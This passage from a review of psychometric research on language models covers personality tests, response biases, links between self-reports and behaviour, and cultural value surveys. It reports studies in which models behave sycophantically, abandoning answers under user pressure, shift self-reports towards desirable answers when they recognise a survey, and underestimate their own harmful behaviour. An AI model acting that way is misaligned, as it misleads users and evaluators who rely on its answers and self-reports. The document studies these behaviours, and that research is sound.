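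- **Reversing the order of the options.** This changed many more answers. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism scale, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism scale.

*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found a worse result for rewording. People's scores on two personality questionnaires barely changed with the wording (correlations of 0.88 to 0.94), while the scores of four models were generally less consistent. The two studies measure consistency differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

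The researchers checked whether the tests related to one another as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (r = 0.47). Respect for authority was associated with more benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43), and concern for fairness with less hostile sexism (−0.37). All three correlations match the human pattern, but with only 17 models, the 95% confidence interval for the largest runs from about zero to 0.78, so the results only weakly support the tests' validity.

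The comparison with behaviour gave worse results. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to a city, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. Test scores had weak positive or negative correlations with what the models did. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models with lower scores tended to behave worse. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but filled women's letters with words about warmth and generosity, which can count against applicants for senior jobs. The researchers used only one task for each construct, and another task might have given a different result. Still, with a negative correlation, the sexism score is not much use for deciding whether a model is safe to deploy.

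### Biases in how models answer

Answer biases could explain many of these failures. A bias of the same size in every respondent changes the intercepts, while one that varies between respondents acts like an extra trait and distorts the loadings. Random sensitivity to the format adds error.

A tendency to agree with every statement mostly cancels out of the average when an inventory has equal numbers of ordinary and reversed statements. It still distorts the factor structure, because the answers group by the direction of the wording. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) found factors that mainly reflected whether a statement was reversed.

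Sühr and colleagues suggest that the cause may be human raters who preferred agreeable answers during post-training. But the bias may not be general. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts, for example whether a contract clause was valid. In English, changing a choice between two labels into a yes-or-no question made the negative answer 31 to 203% more common. In four of the five models, "no" was also more common when the question was "Do you disagree?", where it means the opposite, so these models favoured the word regardless of its meaning. In German and Polish there was no clear pattern. These results suggest that the agree bias on personality inventories depends on the task and format. They do not contradict it, because judging a contract is different from describing oneself.

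**Option order.** Some models favour an option because of its position or number. This explains why reversing the scale changed so many answers in the tests of sexism, racism and morality, and why it moved models closer to the average Norwegian in the study described earlier. Averaging over both orders removes some of the effect, but it cannot recover an opinion from a model that always picks the same position.

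**Social desirability.** People tend to describe themselves in ways that others will approve of. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) provide the main early evidence of the same tendency in models, in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave models a 100-question Big Five inventory in batches of different sizes. When GPT-4 answered 20 questions at a time instead of one, its scores moved towards the desirable end of every trait, by 1.20 human SDs on average. Neuroticism, for instance, fell from 2.87 to 2.02. With batches of ten, the shift was 1.06 SDs for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2.

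After seeing five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey and asking it one question shifted its answers about as much as asking five questions together. This makes it less likely that the longer prompt alone caused the shift.

A tendency to agree with statements does not alone explain the shift either, because GPT-4's scores still moved 0.54 SDs in the desirable direction when the researchers reversed all the statements, compared with 1.15 SDs when they reversed none. If the two biases add together, desirability accounts for about 0.85 SDs, the midpoint of these figures. A balanced inventory does not cancel the desirability bias, because calling oneself tidy and denying that one is messy both raise the conscientiousness score.

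*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) found a similar effect with four newer models and four health questionnaires. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the models gave healthier answers when they saw the whole questionnaire. GPT-4o's depression score fell from 13.5 to 7.3 out of 27. In one of the other two combinations, GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when it saw the whole questionnaire. O'Malley warns that seeing all the questions together could affect the answers in other ways, such as pulling them towards the middle of the scale, and that the study cannot separate these effects from an attempt to look good.

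Asking questions one at a time, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, should reduce this bias but may not eliminate it, because a single question about a sensitive subject can be enough to reveal which answer people would approve of.

### Replacing human tests or adapting them

Some of the researchers who tested the BFI-2 draw a broader conclusion in a position paper, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025). They call it an "ontological error" to treat a language model's score on a personality test as a measurement of the human trait. They compare the test to a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

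An inventory may not measure the same thing in a language model as in people. Psychologists choose its questions and estimate their factor loadings using a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and a model does not belong to that population. The trait itself may not carry over either, since psychologists defined personality by how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaving. Similar average scores in models and people are weak evidence that the trait carries over, because simple answering habits can produce them too.

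A statement about being inventive, which should measure openness, appears to do so less well in GPT-4 than in people. Its standardised loading was 0.60 in 470 people and 0.25 in GPT-4, so openness explained 36% of the variation in people's answers (0.60²) and about 6% in the model's (0.25²). This example is weaker than it looks because the GPT-4 data came from 100 runs of one model without personas. The model's answers to 18 of the 60 questions never varied, so those questions had to be left out. The differences between runs may be only noise, which openness would not explain.

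As a replacement, Sühr and colleagues want researchers to find how models actually differ and build tests around those differences. They point out that, unlike in human testing, researchers can change a model's training data or context and see whether the score changes as the theory predicts. They also list unsolved problems, such as what a representative sample of models would be. About 4,500 models appeared on one public leaderboard, but many derive from the same few base models.

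Lin argues for adapting human tests. If a human questionnaire produces the wrong factors in a model, the construct may still apply to the model but need a different test. In a language model, conscientiousness could mean organising answers systematically and following instructions carefully, though it cannot mean effortful self-discipline. Lin would keep the theoretical idea, remove wording that assumes a body or a life history, replace self-descriptions with concrete situations, and avoid published questions that the model may have seen in training. Researchers would then have to establish reliability and validity from scratch. They would name the result after the behaviour it measures, and keep the human name only if they could show that the human and model measurements are equivalent.

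To stop job applicants from faking their answers, psychologists make them choose between equally flattering statements about different traits. This method has adapted well to language models. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 50 personas with known Big Five levels. They told each model either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction moved all five traits in the desirable direction in every model, for a total of 45 significant shifts. When the models had to choose between paired statements instead, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The scores matched the personas' intended traits somewhat less well, but most correlations stayed above 0.5.

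Another survey method did not carry over from people to models. Researchers often describe a person by many characteristics at once and ask for a judgement, because this hides the purpose of the question and people answer more frankly. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, tried this with people and eleven models. When asked how close they could imagine being to someone, people in Germany gave lower ratings to Muslims and to people from mainly Muslim countries. Some models did the reverse, and rated people from Syria above people from Poland or Ukraine. Tendencies like this were strongest after post-training, and the models still showed bias against disadvantaged groups in less explicit tasks. An explicit mention of religion or nationality may be enough to trigger the approved answer in a model, even when it appears among many other details.

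The position paper that calls for stopping human tests still accepts that some human constructs might apply to models if evidence supports them, and Lin does not accept human tests without new evidence. The two mainly disagree about where to start. Tests built for models are probably better for telling models apart. But a test built only around differences between models cannot show how human-like they are, because it has no human reference, and people may not vary on its axes at all. An adapted test seems better for that purpose, provided researchers also give the same version to people. Adaptation has to change more than the wording, since in the PERSIST study, replacing references to human life left the answers about as unstable as before.

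### What failed invariance leaves possible

If measurement invariance fails, researchers can't treat a difference in average scores as a difference in the trait. GPT-5's extra 1.14 points of conscientiousness then describe only its answers, as does any distance calculated from them. Collecting more answers gives a more precise estimate of the difference but doesn't make it easier to interpret.

An inventory may fail to measure the same thing in models and people even if models have personalities, as Sühr and colleagues acknowledge. The test may be flawed, the trait may take a different form in models, or the researchers may have created their "respondents" badly. The last possibility is a serious concern for studies that use personas, because a set of personas can fail to behave like a human population even when the model itself has a stable profile.

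The failure may also be limited to some questions. Psychologists who compare cultures sometimes find that most questions work the same way in each culture, and they allow for the few that do not. This approach is harder to apply to Zhang and Ma's results, because more than half of the loadings differed, but the matching structure in some newer models is at least a starting point.

Comparisons that leave people out don't require an inventory to measure the same thing in models and people. Researchers can still measure how a prompt changes one model's answers, or whether a model answers consistently. Claims that one model has more of a trait than another need their own check, since two models can differ in how they use a rating scale. Prediction requires less than any of these, because an inventory could measure something quite different in models and people and still predict what models do,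 as long as scores and behaviour were reliably related among models.

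## Whether questionnaire answers predict what models do

Psychologists value personality scores partly because they predict behaviour, such as who will take risks or give in to pressure. An inventory could also predict how language models behave, even without measurement invariance. This would help developers, since asking a model fifty questions takes much less work than testing it in thousands of situations.

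### How well traits predict behaviour in people

In people, broad traits predict specific behaviours only modestly, so models should not be held to a higher standard. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that the correlation between a trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds about 0.20, citing research that goes back to Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*.

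A correlation of 0.20 means that the trait accounts for 4% of the variation in the behaviour (0.20²). If both follow a normal distribution, the chance that someone above the median on the trait is also above the median on the behaviour is

1/2 + arcsin(0.20) / π = 0.56

which is only slightly better than a coin toss. A single act also depends on the stakes, the person's mood and who is watching. Traits are better at predicting average behaviour over many occasions, because these other influences tend to cancel out.

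### Broad traits and single tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, looked for links of this kind in 12 post-trained models, ranging from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, which covers self-control and working towards goals. In separate conversations, they did tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

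- In a test of risk-taking, the model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earned points, while a bad card cost points and ended the game.
- In a test of stereotyping, it assigned words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups.
- In a test of honesty, it answered factual questions and rated its confidence in each answer twice. The researchers checked whether its confidence matched its accuracy and whether the two ratings agreed.
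- In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. The score was how often it switched.

Each model did everything 27 times, with three general instructions, three temperatures and three repeats. For each model and task, the researchers then fitted a mixed-effects regression, which in simplified form is

task score = intercept + b × trait score + effect of temperature + effect of instruction + error

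The coefficient b is the change in behaviour associated with a one-unit rise in the trait. The terms for temperature and instruction account for similarities between runs with the same settings. The researchers compared the sign of each b with the direction of the relationship found in people. For example, agreeable people tend to go along with others' opinions, so a positive b for agreeableness and sycophancy counted as a match.

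About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the usual threshold, so the scores were not pure noise. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the same direction as in humans, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The direction could also reverse with model size, as more agreeable self-descriptions were associated with less sycophancy in the small models and more in the large ones. Qwen3 235B was the only model that matched the human directions clearly more often than chance, at 82% of all links, including those that were not significant.

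This is a poor result, but the design made it hard to find a link like the one seen in people. Each regression used runs of a single model, so it tested, for example, whether GPT-4o was more sycophantic under the settings that made it rate itself as more agreeable. Studies of people compare different individuals, who vary far more than repeated runs of one model do.

Much of the variation between runs may also be noise. Kocielnik and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, used a similar set of temperatures and instructions and measured the Big Five twice under each combination. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the trait. Unreliable scores weaken any correlation:

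observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the behaviour)

If the score has a reliability of 0.10 and the behaviour has a reliability of 1, a true correlation of 0.20 would be observed as 0.20 × √0.10 = 0.06. The regressions are therefore weak evidence on whether a generally agreeable model is also generally sycophantic.

Persona prompts provide a better test because they change the questionnaire scores a lot. Han and colleagues told models to be "agreeable, supportive, compassionate", among other wordings, and tested which scores predicted whether a run had this persona. Self-reported agreeableness was a strong predictor (standardised coefficient 3.95), but sycophancy barely predicted it (0.03). A persona with strong self-control also changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on how many cards the models turned over.

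This seems to conflict with the finding by Serapio-García and colleagues that assigned personalities carried over into social media posts. The difference may be that a persona changes how a model writes, which shows much more in a post than in an answer that is only a number of cards or one word. A compassionate person also has no obvious reason to change their mind about a moral dilemma.

### Advice in realistic situations

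In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on giving advice, which is much closer than card games to what people use chatbots for. They took statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and turned them into situational judgement tests, which describe a situation and ask which course of action to take.

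The researchers tried to rewrite 260 statements as general recommendations. For instance, a statement about trying to see the other person's side when upset became a recommendation that people do this. They dropped statements that could not become advice, such as one about sweating when anxious, which left 155. Gemini 3 then wrote 16 scenarios for each remaining statement. Each scenario was a short request for advice, with one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every scenario, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that none of them objected to.

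For each scenario, ten people from a pool of 550, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, chose the preferable of two actions. The models replied to each scenario 20 times in their own words, and another model matched the replies to the two actions. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten raters preferred waiting, while Grok 4 recommended booking.

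The researchers compared models with people in two ways. Let h be the share of raters who chose the action that expresses the trait, and m the share of the model's replies that recommended it. Directional alignment asks whether the model leans the same way as most people:

(h − 0.5) × (m − 0.5) > 0

Distributional alignment measures how closely the split in the model's replies matches the split in people's choices. The gap is |h − m|, where h is the share of raters who favour an action and m is the share of the model's replies that favour it. If six of ten raters and 19 of 20 replies favour the impulsive action, h is 0.60 and m is 0.95. The model is directionally aligned because both figures are above one half, but the distributional gap is 0.35.

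The researchers measured directional alignment on scenarios where at least 80% of raters agreed. The study's Google Research summary, *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026), describes the large models as close to perfect when the raters were unanimous. When agreement was below 90%, the large models' alignment levelled off in the low to mid 80s per cent, and models with fewer than 25 billion parameters often did little better than chance.

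Ten raters is a small sample, but that probably doesn't explain much of the shortfall. If every level of public support were equally likely beforehand, an eight-to-two majority among the raters would differ from the public's majority view only about 3% of the time. Some disagreements also followed a pattern. The models tended to encourage openness about feelings at work where people preferred composure, and to keep the peace where people would stand their ground.

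When people split about evenly, more than 90% of a model's 20 replies recommended the same action, on average. One person asked the same question 20 times would probably be consistent too, since the variety in human answers comes from asking different people. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore also pooled one reply from each of ten models from different families. Agreement among these models never fell below 83%, whereas ten coin tosses would give 62% on average. Asking a different chatbot would often produce the same advice on a question that divides people.

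The prompt required models to recommend exactly one of two actions, because in early trials most of them answered that both were possible. Their answers may sound less certain in ordinary use. But the instruction didn't specify which action to recommend, so it doesn't explain why they kept choosing the same one.

### What the models said about their own advice

The models also rated their agreement with the rewritten statements from 1 to 7. The researchers compared these ratings with the models' advice in the matching scenarios. They used only scenarios where fewer than 70% of raters agreed, to exclude those with an obviously right answer. Every model rated itself below the midpoint of 4 on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

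The comparison is closer than the one in *The Personality Illusion*, because each scenario comes from the statement it tests. But a rating of 4 and a choice rate of 50% are not equivalent. A sensible person could reject acting without thinking as a general rule and still favour quick action in half of the close calls. The study has no questionnaire ratings from its human raters, so it cannot show whether the gap between ratings and choices is smaller in people.

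How the models rank is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on where the midpoints lie. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not recommend it more. Within individual models, stronger agreement with a statement did not reliably go with more advice in line with it, and for several traits the trend was negative. But 25 models are too few to rule out a link as modest as the human one. An observed correlation of 0.20 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.21 to 0.55.

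### Questions about a specific act

Psychologists can predict people's behaviour better by asking about the act itself. The theory of planned behaviour, which Icek Ajzen set out in 1991, holds that people's actions follow mainly from their intentions, and that an intention depends on three things:

- attitude, or whether the person thinks the act is a good idea
- subjective norm, or whether they feel that others expect it of them
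- perceived behavioural control, or whether they believe they can do it

Questions based on the theory specify an act and its setting, such as whether someone intends to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than whether they are cautious. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a 2001 meta-analysis that found a correlation of about 0.47 between intention and behaviour in people. Intention therefore accounts for about 22% of the variation in behaviour, compared with 4% for a trait that has a correlation of 0.20 with behaviour.

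They adapted the method to 11 models and the same four areas of behaviour. For each task they described two policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains in the card game, and asked the models about each. They then correlated a model's endorsement of a policy with how closely its behaviour followed that policy, using 27 combinations of settings for each policy.

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.25, or 0.40 excluding the stereotyping task. Big Five traits predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. Only 3 of their 88 correlations were significant, fewer than expected by chance.

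The researchers also put the questions and the task in separate conversations, so the model could not see its earlier answers. These are the correlations for attitude in the honesty task and for intention in the others:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 |

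Asking specific questions in the same conversation therefore shrinks the gap between questionnaire answers and behaviour, but partly because the questions change the behaviour. With no questionnaire in the conversation, models switched their answers in 55% of the moral dilemmas. They switched in 43% after questions about deferring to others when uncertain and in 0% after questions about relying on independent judgement, though nobody had told them to follow either policy.

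Even the Big Five questions, which mention neither the dilemmas nor the cards, reduced switching to 17% and raised the average number of cards from 8.9 to 13.2. A questionnaire seems to work as a mild instruction, so a developer who tested for sycophancy right after giving one could conclude that a model was much more independent than users would find it.

Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour across separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, which had matched human directions best in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. The correlation for honesty held up best on average, but mostly because of three models at 0.86 or more. Seven others were at 0.15 or below. Giving the models character descriptions made their questionnaire answers more stable between conversations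 but did not restore the correlation with behaviour in any model that had lost it.

Neither arrangement quite matches the human studies. People often act some time after stating an intention, without the questionnaire in front of them, but they can remember what they said. A model in a new conversation has no memory of its earlier answers. Separate conversations are still the better guide to ordinary use, because few users begin by giving a chatbot a questionnaire.

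The negative correlation for stereotyping (−0.59) needs a different explanation. Kocielnik and colleagues consider it human-like because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But they also note that people's stated and implicit attitudes usually have a weak positive correlation. A simpler account is that the models endorse unbiased sorting but sort words in line with stereotypes, whichever policy the questions describe. Their behaviour then fits the policy they endorse less, which would explain most of the negative correlation. When the researchers compared changes in endorsement with changes in the raw bias score, the correlation was 0.16.

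### Whose behaviour the answers describe

Someone choosing between models needs to know whether the model that describes itself as more cautious actually behaves that way. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tests this with questions about chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The models also replied to 20 ordinary prompts, five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies.

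Self-ratings and human ratings correlated at 0.09 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. This is lower than the modest figure for humans, even though the questions were specific and the ratings covered many replies, both of which should raise the correlation. For caution, the quality on which the human ratings were most reliable, the correlation was −0.14. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, but its confidence interval included zero, and models that rated themselves wordier did not reliably write longer replies. The use of human trait names therefore cannot be the only reason that questionnaires predict so little.

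A positive correlation can also be misleading, because a model may know how AI assistants usually behave without knowing anything specific to itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) separated these two kinds of knowledge using nine behavioural evaluations and a set of models that included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They asked each model to predict how its own behaviour would vary across conditions. For example, each model predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, for each of many exam subjects.

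When a model predicted its own behaviour from a description of the situation, its predictions correlated with what it actually did at 0.04. Showing it the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. Asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging other models' answers about themselves gave 0.35. The most accurate predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which correlated with the model's own behaviour at 0.53. Frontier models were no better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour.

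Asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general had one consistent effect, which was to lower the models' estimates of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points. A similar bias could help explain why every model in the advice study rated itself low on impulsiveness.

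## Value surveys and maps of national cultures

The large value surveys use representative samples of whole countries, so they provide a better human reference than personality norms, which often come from whoever happened to fill in an online test. Researchers can give a model the same survey questions and look for the country whose people give the most similar answers.

The best-known value survey is the World Values Survey (WVS), which has covered religion, family, politics and trust since the 1980s. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its measures to map national cultures. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, gender equality and political participation. The vertical axis runs from traditional values (religion, obedience to authority, family norms)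 to secular-rational values, which give these less weight.

### How countries and models get a position on the map

Eight of the ten measures are single questions about happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride. The other two are indices of which national goals people think should come first and which qualities they think children should learn.

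Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map from 393,536 sets of answers. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the answers that capture the most variation between people, and rotated the first two sums to get the axes. Each respondent's position comes from

z = (answer − human mean) / human SD, for each measure

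PC1 and PC2 = two weighted sums of the ten z values

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. A model's position comes from the same calculation, using the means, standard deviations and weights from the human data, so adding a model doesn't change the map.

The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so two respondents at the same point on the map can still disagree about a lot. The map also hides disagreement within a country. On any one question, a country split evenly between the two ends of the scale gets the same score as a country where everybody chooses the middle.

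### Where the early GPT models fell

Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on a map of 107 countries and territories. They prompted each model to answer as "an average human being" or a similarly described person. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan. The other models were also closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. All five leaned towards self-expression, but their positions on the vertical axis varied.

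In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) used far more of the survey. They compared answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations with answers from OpenAI's GPT on 262 variables, asking GPT each question 1,000 times. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan.

They then correlated each nation's average answers with GPT's across all the variables to get a similarity score for that nation. For 49 of the nations, they also had a published measure of cultural distance from the United States. Similarity and distance correlated at −0.70, so GPT's answers tended to be less like those of people in countries culturally further from the United States.

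This relationship is strong, but the United States may not be the best reference point. Similarity to GPT correlated at 0.85 with both the UN's Human Development Index and income per person (on a log scale). GPT's answers may therefore resemble those of rich, developed countries in general, which would also fit Finland's place beside GPT-4o. Atari and colleagues attribute this to training text that comes mostly from such countries. That explanation is plausible, but neither study could test it.

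### Replications with newer models

These models are now several generations old. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. All ten models that answered enough questions were in the self-expression half of the map.

This result is less specific than a position close to Finland. Gemma 2 2B, at x = 0.88, was not far from the centre. The developer's country also didn't predict the order, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1.28) scored lower on self-expression than all four Chinese models (1.81 to 3.38). The questions were in English, so the Chinese models might have answered differently in Chinese. Nguyen and Ahmad could not place AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, because it refused to answer the question about national pride.

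Positions also depended on the tone of the prompt. Changing the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 map units, which is comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by only 0.11. To compare such instability with real differences, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated, for each model and question,

noise-to-signal ratio = (SD across repeats + SD across rewordings) / SD between models

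The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases. The paper concludes that many of these answers are too unstable to support claims about a model's culture. But the denominator measures how much models differ from one another, so if every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the ratio would be high even though the Western lean was real. A high ratio is therefore a good reason to distrust claims that one model is more secular than another, but a weaker reason to doubt that the models share a Western lean.

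The most recent test, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026), gave the ten measures to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. It asked each model what share of a population would choose each option, and compared the results with 40 countries. Its axes were built differently, so its distances are in different units. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's true position. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so guessing the centre every time would have been more accurate.

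### Comparing whole distributions of answers

A position on the map summarises average answers. Another approach compares the full distribution of people's answers to each question with the model's, which shows whether the model reproduces both their average answer and their disagreements.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models with people on OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from American opinion polls. They read off the probability that a model gave to each answer letter, which provides a distribution without repeated sampling. They then measured its Wasserstein distance from the human distribution. This is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counted as the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves along the answer scale. Dividing by the largest possible distance gives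 a number from 0 to 1.

Suppose 60% of people choose the first of three ordered answers, 30% the second and 10% the third. Model A always gives the first answer. Turning its distribution into the human one means moving 30% of the probability one step and 10% two steps:

(0.30 × 1 + 0.10 × 2) / 2 = 0.25

Model B gives the three answers 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. Only 10% has to move, by one step:

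(0.10 × 1) / 2 = 0.05

By the Wasserstein distance, model A is five times as far from people as model B. Comparing only the most common answers would miss this difference, because people and both models have the same most common answer.

Santurkar and colleagues chose this measure because it accounts for the order of the options. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that picks "a fair amount" counts as closer than one that picks "not at all", whereas many other measures treat the two as equally wrong.

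"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public and 60 groups within it. Every group's opinions were closer to those of the public as a whole than any model's were. OpenAI's base models were mostly closer to the public than its post-trained ones, which matched liberal, educated and wealthy people better than other groups. The most recent post-trained model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which is higher than Democrats would give. Much of its distance from people therefore came from how little its answers varied.

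In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to many countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from the WVS and the Pew Research Center's global surveys. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two distributions option by option and ignores the order of the options. An Anthropic model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers were again too uniform. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

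### What "closest country" can mean

A search for the closest country always finds one, even if the model answers like nobody. The result is hardest to interpret when the model's answers vary less than those of any population. For a model that always gives the first of three answers, such as model A, the Wasserstein distance reduces to

(a country's average answer − 1) / 2

The country in the example has an average of 1.5, which gives a distance of 0.25 as before. A country that splits 80/15/5 has an average of 1.25 and a distance of 0.125, so it counts as closer, although a fifth of its people still disagree with the model. The closest country is the one whose average is most extreme in the model's direction.

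Nguyen and Ahmad found that when a real survey question asked how justifiable homosexuality is, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini consistently gave the maximum rating of 10. A country can average 10 only if every respondent chooses it. A model described as "closest to Finland" can therefore be giving an answer that is popular in Finland, but giving it more uniformly than Finns do.

A model's nearest neighbour may also be another model. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compares how models and people from several cultures rate emotions. Models' answers correlated at 0.72 with one another on average and at 0.47 with people's. Atari and colleagues found that GPT was an outlier from every nation on two of the less important components of the survey. It would help if researchers reported both the model's distance to the closest country and the distances between neighbouring countries,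 and gave the spread of the model's answers separately.

### Naming a country or changing the language

A model's default answers may be Western even if it can predict how people elsewhere would answer. Tao and colleagues tested this by telling models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. GPT-4o's average distance from the countries' actual values fell from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan it fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The instruction reduced the distance for 71% of countries with GPT-4o and for up to 81% with the other models.

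In the study by Daryani and colleagues, naming the country cut the average distance by 61 to 71% for newer models, compared with 35% for GPT-4o. Part of the improvement may come from asking for percentages instead of a single answer. The WVS question about trust has only two options, so if 40% of a country's people trust others, no single answer can match that share. But estimating percentages tests a model's knowledge of a population, not whether it has that population's values.

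The remaining errors were largest for Thailand and other places in East and Southeast Asia. The models' views of countries also seemed out of date. When the prompt gave no year, their answers matched a survey wave that was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. This probably overstates the lag, because there was no later wave to match and random error could therefore only make a model seem out of date. The models also reproduced only 45 to 68% of the change in countries that had moved steadily in one direction, which is better evidence of a lag.

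Models may be better at reproducing WVS results than at estimating cultural differences more generally. Daryani and colleagues found that the differences between countries in the models' answers were mostly as large as the real ones, with clear exceptions for Claude and Qwen. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that when four models estimated how people in different societies judge 150 everyday situations, the differences between societies were less than half as large as the measured ones. One possible reason for this gap is that books and articles often report WVS results by country, so a model can repeat them.

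The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave four models 101 WVS questions in seven languages, covering 13 combinations of language and country. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the distance between the models' answers and people's, compared with asking in English without naming a country, where the distance was between 0.31 and 0.37.

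| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "The user is from this country" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as a person from this country" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "Predict how a person from this country would answer" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, and the gains were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles. Even the best prompts left a distance of 0.27 to 0.29. However, each model gave only one answer per question, which can't reproduce a split of opinion. In the worked example, even the best possible single answer has a distance of 0.25. The scores may therefore understate how much the models know about these countries.

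Translating the questions barely helped, and it made three of the four models slightly worse. Durmus and colleagues had found the same with Russian, Chinese and Turkish. When asked in Russian, their model still answered more like Americans than Russians. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), which covers Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, found that a model's being good at a language doesn't reliably help either.

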